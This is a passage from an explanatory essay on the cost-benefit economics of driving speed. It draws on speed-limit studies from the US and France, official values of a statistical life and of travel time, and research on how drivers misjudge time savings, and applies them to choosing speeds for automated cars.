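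The states had different records, so he combined speeds from roadside monitors, including some from a second round of limit increases in 1996, with crash records from Oregon and Washington, air quality readings from all three states and birth records from California. Raising the limit by 10 mph increased average speed by only 3 to 4 mph. Crashes rose by 14 per cent overall, and fatal crashes by 44 per cent. Within three miles of the affected roads, carbon monoxide rose by 23 per cent and nitrogen dioxide by 15 per cent. Fetal deaths in the last three months of pregnancy rose by about 9 per cent on average across several definitions of the affected area, but the estimates for mothers living within three miles were smaller and not statistically significant.

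A rough check shows that these results are compatible with the power model. If traffic averaged 60 mph beforehand, the model with an exponent of 4 predicts about 25 per cent more fatal crashes for a 3.5 mph increase. The estimate of 44 per cent is higher, but its 95 per cent interval, from about 15 to 80 per cent, includes the predicted value.

Van Benthem then calculated the VSL at which the higher limit would break even, valuing an hour at the average after-tax wage of $15.37.

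| Costs counted | Break-even VSL, 2006 dollars |
|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | $5.1m |
| Also non-fatal crashes | $3.7m |
| Also fuel and climate damage | $2.8m |
| Also fetal and infant health | $2.0m |
| Also adult health | $0.9m |
| Driver's own costs only | $6.0m |

He used a VSL of $7.4 million, so the higher limit's costs exceeded its benefits even when he counted only fatal crashes. When he counted every cost except adult health, it cost society $345 million a year and brought $156 million in benefits. Going faster benefited a driver with a VSL below $6.0 million but not one with a VSL of $7.4 million, so his finding that speeding up was rational for many drivers depends on how much their VSLs differ.

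Pollution accounts for much of the gap between the private and social figures, and cars have become cleaner since 1987. Van Benthem expects that raising a limit from 55 to 65 mph today would cause little extra pollution. His estimates of adult health effects were also uncertain, because he took them from other research instead of measuring them. For an electric robotaxi, the $3.7 million figure for crashes alone is more relevant, and it is only half of his VSL. The result also depends on the value of time. When he followed USDOT's guidelines, which value personal travel at 60 per cent of the wage, the break-even VSL with all costs counted fell to $80,000.

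His data show whether 65 mph was better than 55, but not which speed was best. He concludes that the best limit was below 55 mph, but probably only slightly, because driving slower than that hardly reduces fuel use or pollution.

### Lowering the limit in France

France made the opposite change in July 2018, when it cut the limit on two-way rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h. The government asked Cerema, a public engineering agency, to evaluate the change. Cerema's *Lowering the speed limit to 80 km/h* (2020) found that average speed fell by 3.3 km/h. Deaths on rural roads other than motorways fell by 12 per cent relative to the rest of the network, with an estimated error of 3.6 percentage points. Journeys took about one second longer per kilometre. Drivers thought they had lost more than two minutes on trips that took about 50 seconds longer.

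Nobody had reliable traffic figures for these roads, so Cerema compared 2017 with 2019 using a low and a high estimate of traffic. Amounts are in millions of euros a year, at 2015 values.

| | Low traffic | High traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | +708.5 | +708.5 |
| Injuries prevented | +492.8 | +492.8 |
| Time lost | −720.9 | −917.5 |
| Fuel saved | +251.8 | +320.5 |
| Carbon dioxide avoided | +54.4 | +69.2 |
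| Signs and publicity | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Total | +780.3 | +667.2 |

If only the reduction in deaths had been counted as a benefit, it would not have outweighed the lost travel time. There were 216 fewer deaths, and travellers lost 79 to 100 million hours, or 365,000 to 465,000 hours per death prevented. At the French values of €3.2 million for a death and €8.90 for an hour, preventing one death is worth about 360,000 hours. The lower limit had a net benefit because of the added reductions in injuries and fuel use. At the US rate of 628,000 hours per death, the reduction in deaths would have been enough by itself.

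The surplus is less certain than it appears in the table, because it assumes that the drop in speed adds only one second per kilometre. That figure comes from whole journeys, which may include slow stretches where the limit makes no difference. If average speed had been 85 km/h, a drop of 3.3 km/h would add 1.7 seconds per kilometre. If that were the true loss, the surplus would shrink to about €270 million with low traffic and almost nothing with high traffic.

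France later let its departments, the local authorities in charge of most of these roads, return to 90 km/h, and 45 had done so on at least some roads by the end of 2022. Ledoux, Malagutti and Salathé (2024), in *Relèvement de la Vitesse Maximale Autorisée à 90 km/h sur certaines routes*, compared 2019 with 2022. Deaths outside towns and off motorways rose by 1.4 per cent in the departments that raised limits and fell by 1.8 per cent in the others. They estimated 83 excess deaths in the departments that raised limits. If speed explained the difference, departments that raised the limit on more of their roads should have done worse, but they did not clearly do so. Changes in travel after the pandemic may also have contributed, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the original cut.

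In Germany, where about 70 per cent of the motorway network has no binding limit, economists disagree even about how to do the calculation. Gössling and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a general limit of 130 km/h would bring a net benefit of almost €1 billion a year. *A commentary on "The economic cost of a 130 kph speed limit"* (2024) replied that they had disregarded basic principles of cost-benefit analysis. Maike Metz-Peeters separately estimated the savings in crash costs from speed limits at about €216 million a year, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2025). She warns that this may not hold for a general limit, because drivers could adapt and crash even less, or they could stop treating a posted limit as a sign of danger.

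### When safer travel leads to more deaths

These calculations give the cost of each kilometre, but the number of kilometres travelled can also change. When travel becomes faster, cheaper or more pleasant, people travel more, which economists call *induced travel*. Total deaths equal the risk of death per kilometre multiplied by the distance travelled, so they can rise even when each kilometre becomes safer.

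Geary and Danks illustrate this with round numbers close to the American ones. People drive 3 trillion miles a year, with one death per 100 million miles, so 30,000 people die each year. Automated cars then lower the death rate per mile by 10 per cent. But blind and elderly people who could not drive start to travel by car, and others switch from trains so that they can work in private. If distance rises by 20 per cent, 32,400 people die each year, which is 2,400 more than before.

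The example depends on the safety improvement being small. If the death rate falls by 10 per cent, an 11 per cent increase in travel cancels the benefit. If it falls by 80 per cent, travel would have to grow fivefold, which is hard to imagine.

Induced travel matters much more if the safer car also drives faster. One estimate cited by Elvik is that car trips fall by 0.76 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in journey time. At 122 km/h instead of 88, a kilometre takes 28 per cent less time, so by that estimate people would travel about 28 per cent further. Deaths per kilometre would be 28 per cent lower, but total deaths would fall by only 7 per cent. With the 0.96 per cent he cites for commuting, they would fall by 1 per cent. Cheaper fares or new groups of travellers could then raise total deaths above their original level. These figures are rough because researchers did not estimate such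 responses for so large a change in speed.

More deaths would not necessarily make the change bad, because the additional trips have value to the people who take them. Geary and Danks accept that regulators might tolerate more deaths for a time so that people who cannot drive can get around. They object to approving automated cars on safety grounds without asking how much further people will travel. One of their proposals is to let the number of licensed vehicles grow only as safety improves, for example by another 10,000 for each percentage point of improvement.

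## The values governments use and how they differ between countries

The earlier worked example used official American values and gave a best speed of 88 km/h. With official French values, the best speed for the same car on the same road would be 98 km/h, and the car would cause 56 per cent more deaths per kilometre. Governments base their values on research, but they also have to choose which studies to trust, which costs to count and whose income to use.

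### How the United States sets its values

The US Department of Transportation has published guidance on the value of a statistical life (VSL) since 1993. It based its figure for 2007, $5.8 million, on five studies, four of them meta-analyses. The US Department of Transportation (2011) built on that figure and told analysts to use $6.2 million. Two years later, it decided that the older wage studies had relied on weak data about deaths at work, and switched to the average of nine newer ones. The VSL rose by 47 per cent to $9.1 million, far more than inflation could explain.

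Most papers report several results, so the department also had to choose which to use from each study. It generally took the one the author seemed to prefer, or averaged them if the author had no clear preference. One of the nine studies gave a range of $5.2 million to $12.9 million, and the department counted it as $9.05 million in the overall average.

Since 2013 the department has updated the figure every year with a formula:

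new VSL = old VSL × (new prices / old prices) × (new real income / old real income)^ε

The exponent ε is the *income elasticity*, the percentage change in VSL that goes with a 1 per cent change in income. The department measures income by the median weekly earnings of American workers, because a few very high earners would pull up the mean. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose by 3.23 per cent and real earnings by 1.79 per cent, so with an elasticity of 1.0 the VSL rose by about 5 per cent, to $9.6 million. Putnam and Coes (2021), in *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, told analysts to apply the formula themselves from then on and said the department would rewrite its guidance only for larger changes of method. The formula gives $13.7 million for 2024 and, according to USDOT, $14.2 million for 2025.

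Most of the increase in the VSL since 2012 comes from inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 37 per cent between 2012 and 2024, which alone would have brought the VSL to about $12.4 million. The rest comes from growth of about 10 per cent in real earnings.

The US Department of Transportation considered the research on elasticity unsettled and chose 1.0 as a compromise between low and high estimates. Until 2013 it used 0.55, from a 2003 review by Viscusi and Aldy. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak later estimated 1.44 overall, falling from 2.24 for workers on low incomes to 1.23 for those on high incomes, and Costa and Kahn estimated 1.5 to 1.6. The choice matters little for updates within one country, since an elasticity of 0.55 would give a 2024 VSL of about $13.1 million and one of 1.44 about $14.3 million.

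USDOT calculates the value of travel time (VTT) by dividing the median household's annual income by 2,080 working hours, then taking 50 percent of the result for local personal trips and 70 percent for trips between cities. Median household income in 2015 was $56,516, or $27.20 an hour, so an hour of local personal travel was worth $13.60. The same rule gives the 2024 figure of $20.10.

The national rule values travel time at half of household income divided by one person's working hours. Many households have two earners, so the official value of travel time (VTT) in 2015 was 78 per cent of the median wage of $17.40 an hour. California's transport department, Caltrans, instead uses half of the state's average hourly wage. That gave $16.45 in 2021, or about $18.90 in 2024 dollars, which is less than the national figure even though California is one of the richer states.

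The department tells analysts to repeat their calculations with higher and lower values. In 2016 it gave a range of $5.4 million to $13.4 million around its VSL of $9.6 million, and valued time spent on local personal travel at 35 to 60 per cent of income. Scaled up to 2024, these ranges are about $7.7 million to $19.1 million for a death and $14.10 to $24.10 for an hour. Combining the lowest VSL with the highest value of time gives 320,000 hours per expected death and a best speed of 101 km/h in the worked example, while the opposite combination gives 1.36 million hours and 76 km/h. The department does not say how likely the true VSL is to lie inside its range, because it has no reliable way to estimate this.

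### Official values side by side

Dividing a country's VSL by its VTT gives the number of hours its officials treat as equal to one expected death. The exchange rate cancels out, and so does inflation if both values come from the same year. The table gives amounts in euros and the best speed for the worked example.

| Country | Year of values | Preventing one death | One hour of travel | Hours per expected death | Best speed |
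|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 | €12.7m | €20.20 | 628,000 | 88 km/h |
| United States | 2015 | €8.6m | €12.70 | 680,000 | 87 km/h |
| Sweden | 2018 for a death, 2024 for an hour | €3.9m | €9.15 | 426,000 | 95 km/h |
| France | 2015 | €3.2m | €8.90 | 360,000 | 98 km/h |

The Swedish row is the least certain. The Local's *Sweden's traffic regulator increases 'value' of road safety* (2018) puts the value of a death at 40.5 million kronor. The value of an hour, 95 kronor, comes from *ASEK 8.0* (Broberg, 2024), a list of changes to the Swedish appraisal rules. Analysts use this single figure, which is half the average wage after tax, to test their results rather than as the main value. If Sweden's VSL has risen since 2018, as prices have, the true ratio is higher than 426,000.

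Higher American incomes explain only part of the difference between the US and France. In 2015 the US government valued an hour of travel time at 1.4 times the French figure, roughly in line with incomes, but valued preventing a death at 2.7 times the French figure. If the value of preventing a death rises in proportion to income (an elasticity of 1.0), Americans would have to earn 2.7 times as much as the French to explain that ratio, and they do not. Most of the gap in hours per death therefore comes from how the two governments value preventing a death.

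Older values of travel time are even harder to explain by income. USDOT collected the values European studies recommended for car commuters and projected them to 2008 dollars using growth in American household income.

| Country | Year of original value | Value of one hour, 2008 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2005 | $18.52 |
| Switzerland | 2003 | $18.41 |
| France | 1998 | $13.27 |
| Denmark | 2004 | $12.46 |
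| Norway | 1995 | $9.33 |
| United Kingdom | 2002 | $9.15 |
| Sweden | 1994 | $6.77 |

Norway and Sweden were richer than Spain, yet they valued an hour of travel time at half Spain's figure or less. All of these countries may have replaced their figures since, so the table shows how far methods can diverge but is not a guide to current policy. With the VSL held constant, the gap between Spain's and Sweden's values of time would change the best speed by 22 per cent.

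### Method, coverage and politics

A change of method can change a value more than decades of income growth would. Sweden's 2018 figure was 69 per cent higher than the 24 million kronor it replaced. In the worked example, that rise would lower the best speed by 10 per cent and deaths per kilometre by 34 per cent. In Norway, by contrast, the value of an hour rose faster than the value of preventing a death, so the number of hours valued the same as preventing one death fell by about 40 per cent between the two sets of estimates Elvik compared.

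The US and many other countries value business travel time at the cost of employing the traveller. Britain's Department for Transport switched in 2016 to estimates from its own survey of what employers would pay to save that time, which were about a third lower. For personal travel, countries value time at different percentages of different measures of income. Australia and New Zealand have used 40 per cent of average earnings, and a 2001 French review recommended 42 per cent of gross wages.

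Governments also differ in what they count as the cost of a death. Silla and Tervonen (2018), in *Onnettomuuskustannuksiin kuuluvan hyvinvoinnin menetyksen arvottaminen maksuhalukkuusmenetelmällä*, a study for Finland's transport safety agency, divide it into three parts:

- direct costs, such as rescue, medical care and damaged vehicles
- the victim's lost contribution to the economy
- the victim's own loss of wellbeing, which surveys of willingness to pay can measure.

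A country that adds up all three has to avoid counting the same loss twice. People who say what they would pay to stay alive are already thinking of the income they would earn and spend, so adding their full lost earnings would overstate the total. But the taxes they would have paid, and the costs to hospitals and employers, are additional losses to other people.

These additions are small in the United States, where the VSL is high. *Crash Cost Methodology*, from the federal truck safety agency (FMCSA), adds lost productivity, medical and legal costs, congestion and other items to the VSL. It puts the cost of a fatal crash involving a large truck at $15.2 million in 2023 dollars, 15 per cent above that year's VSL of $13.2 million. The additions for a single death are smaller, because some fatal crashes kill or injure several people. Counting the full 15 per cent would lower the best speed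 by about 3 per cent.

SWOV's *Road crash costs* estimates the full cost to society of a road death in the Netherlands at about €7.2 million in 2022. This total is easy to mistake for a VSL, but it is not directly comparable with the Swedish and French figures. The study puts a serious injury at €1.2 million, a sixth of the figure for a death, compared with slightly more than a tenth on the American scale. Serious injuries make up about 70 per cent of the total cost of Dutch crashes and deaths only 17 per cent, so a developer who looked only at deaths would miss most of the harm.

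A government can drop a value from its calculations for political reasons, without any new evidence about the harm. Riesenberg (2026) told grant applicants in *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis for the Nationally Significant Multimodal Freight and Highway* that the US transport department stopped recommending a value for carbon dioxide in May 2025, following an executive order. The department kept its VSL and VTT, and Caltrans still lists carbon dioxide at $48 a ton among California's own values.

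### Borrowing a value from another country

Many countries have no VSL study of their own. Their analysts can take a foreign figure and adjust it for income, a method called *value transfer*:

VSL at home = VSL abroad × (income at home / income abroad)^ε

The meta-analysis *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) is 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 elsewhere. Much of the difference comes from income, because the elasticity is higher among poorer people. The resulting average VSLs are $6.4 million in high-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income ones, $420,000 in lower-middle-income ones and $107,000 in the poorest group. Estimates for single countries run from $45,000 to $18.3 million.

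Few VSL studies cover poor countries. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, a companion analysis of surveys, combines 937 estimates from 23 countries with 208 from nine studies in low- and middle-income countries, but covers only 27 countries in total. For most of the world, the VSL is therefore projected from estimates made in richer countries.

If a middle-income country had a quarter of American income, an elasticity of 1.0 would reduce the US VSL of $13.7 million to $3.4 million. An elasticity of 0.6, the middle of the range for the US, would give $6.0 million, and 1.5 would give $1.7 million. The value of travel time (VTT) also has to be adjusted for income. USDOT assumes an elasticity of 1.0 for VTT, but it cites three reviews that recommended 0.7 to 0.8 for updating personal values over time. It also cites Gwilliam's suggestion that the World Bank value an adult's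 hour at 30 per cent of household income and a child's at 15 per cent.

| VSL elasticity | Rule for VTT | VSL | VTT | Hours per expected death | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Elasticity of 1.0 | $3.4m | $5.45 | 628,000 | 88 km/h |
| 0.6 | Elasticity of 1.0 | $6.0m | $5.45 | 1,094,000 | 79 km/h |
| 1.0 | Elasticity of 0.75 | $3.4m | $7.71 | 444,000 | 94 km/h |
| 1.5 | Elasticity of 0.75 | $1.7m | $7.71 | 222,000 | 108 km/h |
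| 1.0 | 30% of household income | $3.4m | $3.02 | 1,136,000 | 78 km/h |

If VSL and VTT rise with income at the same rate, the hours per death and the best speed are the same in rich and poor countries. If VSL rises faster than VTT, people in poorer countries should accept more risk to save an hour, and the best speed is higher there. If deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, the best speed is proportional to income raised to the power of (VTT elasticity − VSL elasticity)/5.

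The row with 0.6 is the least suitable for a poorer country because it applies an elasticity estimated among Americans to people with much lower incomes. An elasticity of 1.0 or slightly more fits the international evidence better. The right elasticity for VTT is less certain. USDOT keeps 1.0 partly for convenience, because business VTT follows pay by definition and a lower elasticity for personal travel would widen the gap between them every year. That is a sensible reason for a rule-maker, but it isn't evidence of how people's own valuations change as they grow richer.

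The table also assumes that roads are equally dangerous everywhere. If the middle-income country has three times as many deaths per kilometre at a given speed, its best speed is 20 per cent lower, falling from 94 to 76 km/h in the row with elasticities of 1.0 and 0.75. The danger of the road then affects the best speed more than the difference between the two elasticities does.

Borrowing values from a country with a similar income avoids the problem of elasticity, but the values can still be a poor fit. Finland has used Swedish results for the loss of wellbeing from road deaths and injuries because its own study would be difficult and expensive. Silla and Tervonen warn that this may distort Finnish values, since crash risks differ between the two countries and the average Finn may feel differently about risk than the average Swede. Sweden announced its 69 per cent increase about three months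 after their study appeared. Finnish officials could then either adopt the increase, although nothing had changed in Finland, or keep using a figure that Sweden had abandoned.

Silla and Tervonen recommended a limited Finnish survey using market research companies' existing internet panels. Such a survey would be cheap, but panel members are not always typical of the population, as Norway's travel time study found. Silla and Tervonen concluded that without a survey, Finland would have to keep borrowing values from other countries.

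### One car in several countries

A company that sells the same automated car in the United States and France could program it to use the local values for safety and travel time in each country. The people who bear the risk and lose the time live in the country where the car drives, and officials there already use those values to decide which bends to straighten and which junctions to rebuild. A car using American values might drive slowly on a French road that engineers designed for a different balance between safety and time.

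Much of the difference between official ratios comes from differences in methods rather than in what people want. A fleet tied to Sweden's official value would have slowed by 10 per cent in 2018 because analysts had revised a figure. A car crossing from Sweden into Finland could change how it drives at the border because only one of the two governments had updated its official values.

A developer would do better to use the same ratio of hours per expected death everywhere and adapt the car's driving to local danger. Road design, lighting, the number of pedestrians and how other people drive all change the risk of a given speed, and the developer can measure many of them. If a government has deliberately chosen a ratio for driving, that is a good reason to depart from the common one, and a stronger reason than a figure officials borrowed to appraise bridges.

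The common ratio could not simply combine the value of a statistical life (VSL) from one country with the value of an hour from another. Dividing an American VSL of $13.7 million by another country's value of $5.45 per hour gives 2.5 million hours per death. That ratio would lower the best speed to 67 km/h for people who had never agreed to value safety so highly relative to their time. A developer can avoid this by taking both values from the same population.

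### One value for rich and poor

Most governments do not adjust the VSL for income within their own country. The US Department of Transportation requires a single national value regardless of people's age, income, mode of travel or the type of risk they face, although several of the wage studies it considered estimated separate VSLs for men and women, black and white workers, immigrants and smokers. The department explains that its rules usually affect a broad cross-section of people, and refers to "other policy reasons" without listing them. The department's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) encourages applicants to use local data for inputs such as the number of people in each car, but asks them to use national values for deaths and time.

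Economists can object that a single value makes poor people buy more safety than they want. Suppose a rule costs each person in a poor town $100 and lowers their risk of death by one in 100,000. At the national VSL of $13.7 million, the benefit is worth $137 per person, so the rule passes. If incomes in the town are half the national average and the elasticity is 1.0, residents would pay only $68.50 for that reduction in risk, so the rule leaves them worse off by their own judgement.

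The objection is sound only when the people who gain the safety also give up the money or time it requires. When a passing car slows down near a pedestrian, the pedestrian is safer but the driver loses the time. A low VSL would only let the driver put the pedestrian at greater risk to save time.

Income-based values would be especially harmful in a driving system because a car would drive faster when carrying a rich passenger among poor pedestrians, and slower in the reverse case. If a passenger has twice the average income and nearby pedestrians have half the average, income elasticities of 1.0 double the value of the passenger's hour and halve the value of each pedestrian's risk. One expected death then equals 157,000 hours instead of 628,000. If pedestrians bear all the risk, the best speed rises by 32 per cent and deaths per kilometre triple.

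Using a single value of a statistical life (VSL) and a single value of travel time (VTT) for everyone is less of a problem when the risk falls on the passenger, because the same person bears the risk and saves the time. If VSL and VTT rise with income at the same rate, rich and poor passengers would accept the same added risk to save an hour, so the single values give roughly the trade-off each passenger would have chosen.

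Governments are less strict about using a single value for time. USDOT generally uses one value for travellers who could easily switch between types of transport, such as car and bus. But for trips by air or high-speed rail, it multiplies the VTT by 1.9 for personal travel and 2.5 for business travel, because those passengers have higher incomes. In 2015 an hour of business air travel was valued at $63.20, while the VSL was $9.6 million for everyone. One expected death therefore equalled 152,000 hours of business air travel but 706,000 hours of local personal travel.

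A robotaxi company could copy this approach for a premium service. If it valued its customers' time at twice the average and kept the national VSL, its cars would drive 15 per cent faster and cause 74 per cent more deaths per kilometre. Some of those killed would be people who could not afford the fare. A fleet should therefore use the same VTT for all passengers, whatever they pay.

### One value for young and old

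Age has caused more public argument than income. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency placed a lower value on the lives of people over 65 when it analysed an air pollution plan called Clear Skies. After an outcry over this "senior discount", American agencies avoided using lower values for older people.

In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, told analysts to test their results with a VSL for under-18s of $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the doubling was based on four surveys, two of them outside the United States, and the respondents included groups of parents in Milan and Orlando. The surveys covered deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, not accidents with products.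 Some of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant.

The commission also objected that the value assigned to a person's life would halve at 18, and that courts might strike down rules that depended on an unusual multiplier. Critics of the guidance, including Viscusi, had argued that doubling the VSL could make bad rules look worthwhile. Politics also played a part, because a 2025 executive order had brought independent agencies such as the commission under White House guidance on these calculations.

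The weakness of the surveys is a good reason not to double the VSL for children, but parents may still value a child's safety more than their own. A single value is a convention that agencies can defend in court and apply consistently. The commission notes that it can still prioritize protecting children when it chooses which rules to pursue, and that Congress has sometimes waived the requirement for a cost-benefit analysis.

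A developer could similarly double the VSL near a school, which would lower the best speed by 13 per cent. Doubling the estimated crash risk would have the same effect. That estimate should already be higher near a school because children are harder to see than adults and more likely to run into the road, so the car can slow down for them without a separate VSL.

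## Whether to rely on what people do or what they say

The United States bases its price of a road death on workers' wages, and several other countries base theirs on surveys. People also trade safety for time on the road, when they choose a speed or elect the politicians who set speed limits. Those choices imply a much lower price of risk than the official US figure. A developer who copied them would have the car in the worked example drive at 109 km/h or more instead of 88, which would cause at least 2.4 times as many deaths per kilometre. That would be a mistake if drivers misjudge how much time they save by driving faster or ignore the people they endanger, and there is evidence that they do both.

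### What American speed limits imply

When Congress let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph in 1987, forty did so at once. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, reasoned that a state would raise the limit only if it valued the hours saved more than the lives lost. If a state accepts one additional expected death for every 125,000 hours saved, it values preventing that death at no more than 125,000 hours. Its choice therefore gives an upper bound on the value of a statistical life (VSL).

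Their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), describes the data, which cover traffic, deaths and speeds from 1982 to 1993 in 21 states that raised the speed limit and seven that kept it at 55 mph. Like van Benthem, they also compared rural interstates with roads in the same state that had to stay at 55.

A simple comparison of speeds and deaths showed almost no relationship, probably because people slow down on dangerous roads and in bad weather. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore used *instrumental variables*, looking only at changes in speed that came with the new limit. They found that travel time fell by 1.0 to 1.1 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in deaths. Before the change, people in the adopting states drove about 1.18 million hours on rural interstates for every death there. Multiplying those hours by the ratio of the two percentage changes gives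 117,000 to 133,000 hours saved per additional death.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that average speed rose by 2.5 mph and the death rate by about 35 per cent, so 125,000 hours were saved for each life lost. At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third.

These are hours of vehicle travel, but many cars carry more than one person. Van Benthem uses an average of 1.695 people per car, which raises the figure to about 212,000 hours of people's time. That is still only a third of the official 628,000. The worked example's best speed of 109 km/h comes from this corrected figure. Because the figure is an upper limit, the best speed could be higher.

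Estimates for individual states ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. A negative value makes no sense, but Ashenfelter and Greenstone could not reject the hypothesis that the true value was the same in all 21 states and the estimates differed only by chance. They also used the state estimates to show how publication bias works. The average across all 21 was $1.14 million, but the average of the three statistically significant estimates was twice that.

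### Voters or legislators

The result reflects a public preference only if legislators knew the likely effects of the higher limit and acted as a typical driver would have wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone defend both assumptions. They note that the National Research Council published a widely circulated report on speed and deaths in 1984, and that no state that raised its limit later reversed the decision.

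Neither point is conclusive. A legislator may have read the report and still expected fewer deaths than the new limit caused, and a state's choice shows only how it weighed the deaths it expected. Voters who liked driving faster may also have had little idea of the risk, and so would not have asked for a reversal.

Van Benthem offers two explanations of why governments raised speed limits even though, by his calculations, the costs to society exceeded the benefits. They may have responded to what drivers wanted for themselves. City residents, for example, could drive faster on rural freeways without breathing the extra pollution there. Or governments may have lacked information, since official documents hardly mentioned non-fatal crashes or pollution, and most of the evidence linking pollution to health did not yet exist. Under either explanation, the 1987 decisions are a poor guide to how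 a well-informed public would weigh the risks to everyone.

An article in Access Magazine disputes that the higher speed limit increased deaths. Its author argues that enforcing 55 mph took police away from other safety work and pushed some fast drivers onto side roads, and finds that highway deaths fell after the change. Van Benthem's 44 per cent rise in fatal crashes covers only the roads where the limit went up, so it does not rule out a fall elsewhere. If legislators expected deaths to fall overall, they faced no trade-off between safety and travel time, and we cannot infer from their decision how they would weigh one against the other.

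### What drivers' own choices imply

Drivers choose a speed on every trip, so researchers can also infer a VSL from them without going through a legislature. Jondrow, Bowes and Levy, in *The Optimal Speed Limit*, weigh the time saved against only the driver's own fuel and crash risk. If fuel is left out, rearranging the earlier formula for the best speed gives the VSL implied by a driver's speed v:

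VSL = VTT × v₀ⁿ / (n × r × vⁿ⁺¹)

Here r covers only the driver's own risk of death. Suppose a driver's time is worth $21.80 an hour and the driver bears half of the risk of 7.5 deaths per billion kilometres in the worked example. With an exponent of 4, driving at 110 km/h implies a VSL of $9.0 million, 120 km/h implies $5.8 million, and 130 km/h implies $3.9 million. An extra 10 km/h lowers the implied VSL by about a third, so small errors in measuring speed, or a driver's fear of a fine, can change the estimate a lot.

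The VSL inferred from drivers' speeds also depends on the risk they think they face. If the driver doing 110 km/h believes the risk is half what it really is, the VSL behind the choice is $18 million, not $9 million. Some people also enjoy driving fast, which van Benthem leaves out of his calculation. A researcher who ignores that enjoyment will conclude that these drivers value safety less than they do. A passenger may not enjoy the speed.

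How drivers' speed responds to fuel prices is a better guide to the value of time than speed alone, because drivers see the price of fuel but not the crash risk that speed adds. Van Benthem cites one such estimate, by Hendrik Wolff, which valued an hour at 54 per cent of the average wage. USDOT uses a similar figure for local personal trips, half of hourly household income.

Seat belt use gives another set of estimates. Suppose that buckling up takes five seconds and lowers the chance of dying on a trip by one in 50 million. At $20.10 an hour, five seconds are worth 2.8 cents, so a person who buckles up has a VSL of at least $1.4 million. As with the price of a helmet, this sets only a minimum, and it is harder to interpret because people may buckle up partly to avoid a fine.

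Researchers can narrow the range by comparing many people who face different risks and costs. *Automobile Seatbelt Usage and the Value of Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Hakes, 2007) uses seatbelt use to estimate a value of statistical life (VSL) of $1.9 million to $8.4 million. Respondents who stated a higher VSL in the survey were more likely to wear a belt, and the stated values did not differ significantly from those implied by belt use. This is the best evidence here that what people do and what they say can agree, although a range that wide would be compatible with many different survey results.

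### How drivers misjudge the time they save

The time saved by going faster over a distance D is

time saved = D × (1/V₁ − 1/V₂)

where V₁ is the old speed and V₂ the new one. Over 10 km, going from 30 to 40 km/h shortens the trip from 20 minutes to 15. Going from 70 to 110 km/h shortens it from 8.6 minutes to 5.5, so an increase four times as large saves only 3.1 minutes.

Most people misjudge how much time a higher speed saves. When Svenson (2008), in *Decisions among time saving options*, asked people which of two road improvements would save more time, they favoured raising the average speed from 70 to 110 km/h over raising it from 30 to 40, although the second saves more over the same distance. He calls this error the *time-saving bias*. He had earlier found that people's estimates follow an incorrect formula, in which the saving is proportional to (V₂ − V₁)/V₂, where V₁ is the original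 speed and V₂ the higher one. In an example from Peer (2010), *Exploring the time-saving bias*, a driver who goes from 40 to 60 km/h over 20 km saves 10 minutes but expects to save about seven. Fitting the formula to that example gives the following perceived savings for a 10 km trip.

| Change in speed | Minutes saved | Minutes people would expect to save |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 km/h | 5.0 | 2.6 |
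| 40 to 60 km/h | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 70 to 110 km/h | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 110 to 130 km/h | 0.8 | 1.6 |

This formula implies that people underestimate the time saved when they start below about 57 km/h and overestimate it when they start above. A driver on a fast road would therefore take too much risk and use too much fuel to save very little time. In the worked example, a driver who judged every risk correctly but used this formula to judge time would drive at 98 km/h instead of 88 and cause 54 per cent more deaths per kilometre.

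That is probably an overestimate, because Peer found smaller errors. He asked 79 drivers, with an average age of 25, how long a 40 km trip would take a truck driver who sped up from 40 km/h. They underestimated the saving by 8 per cent on average, whereas the formula predicts about 30 per cent. For a tractor starting at 10 km/h, they underestimated it by 24 per cent. One result contradicted the theory, because they overestimated the saving by 16 per cent for a cheetah that sped up from 50 km/h over 100 metres.

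The bias can also lead to speeding in town, where people underestimate the time saved by driving faster. When Peer asked drivers what speed would get them somewhere by a given time, their answers were 9 to 12 per cent too high. A late driver may therefore drive faster than the deadline requires. Peer cites a study in which a third of drivers caught speeding gave time pressure as the reason.

Experience at the wheel does not seem to stop people from misjudging how much time they save by driving faster. In the experiment behind *The time-saving bias*, people drove a stretch of road in a simulator, then drove it again at the speed they thought would save exactly three minutes. They still misjudged the speed they needed, even though they had just felt how long the first drive took. *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior* argues that drivers who make this mistake go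 faster than is best even for themselves.

Data from real trips show that speeding usually saves little time. Researchers at the University of Minnesota analysed 120 million American car trips from four days in 2021, on roads with limits of 45 mph or more. Scientific American's *Speeding may be costing drivers far more than a ticket* reports that drivers exceeded the limit on 43.2 per cent of the trips, and Fortune (2026) reports that they spent nearly 12 per cent of their driving time above it. If everyone had kept to the limit, the country would have saved $22 million of fuel a day, and each person would have lost about 54 seconds, according to Nature Asia (2026).

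This does not prove that speeding is irrational. At $21.80 an hour, 54 seconds are worth 33 cents, while the fuel saving is about 7 cents for each of 330 million Americans. To offset the lost time, slower driving would also have to prevent about 2,300 deaths a year, around 5 per cent of all US road deaths in 2021. It may well do so, but the study did not measure crashes.

### How drivers misjudge risk

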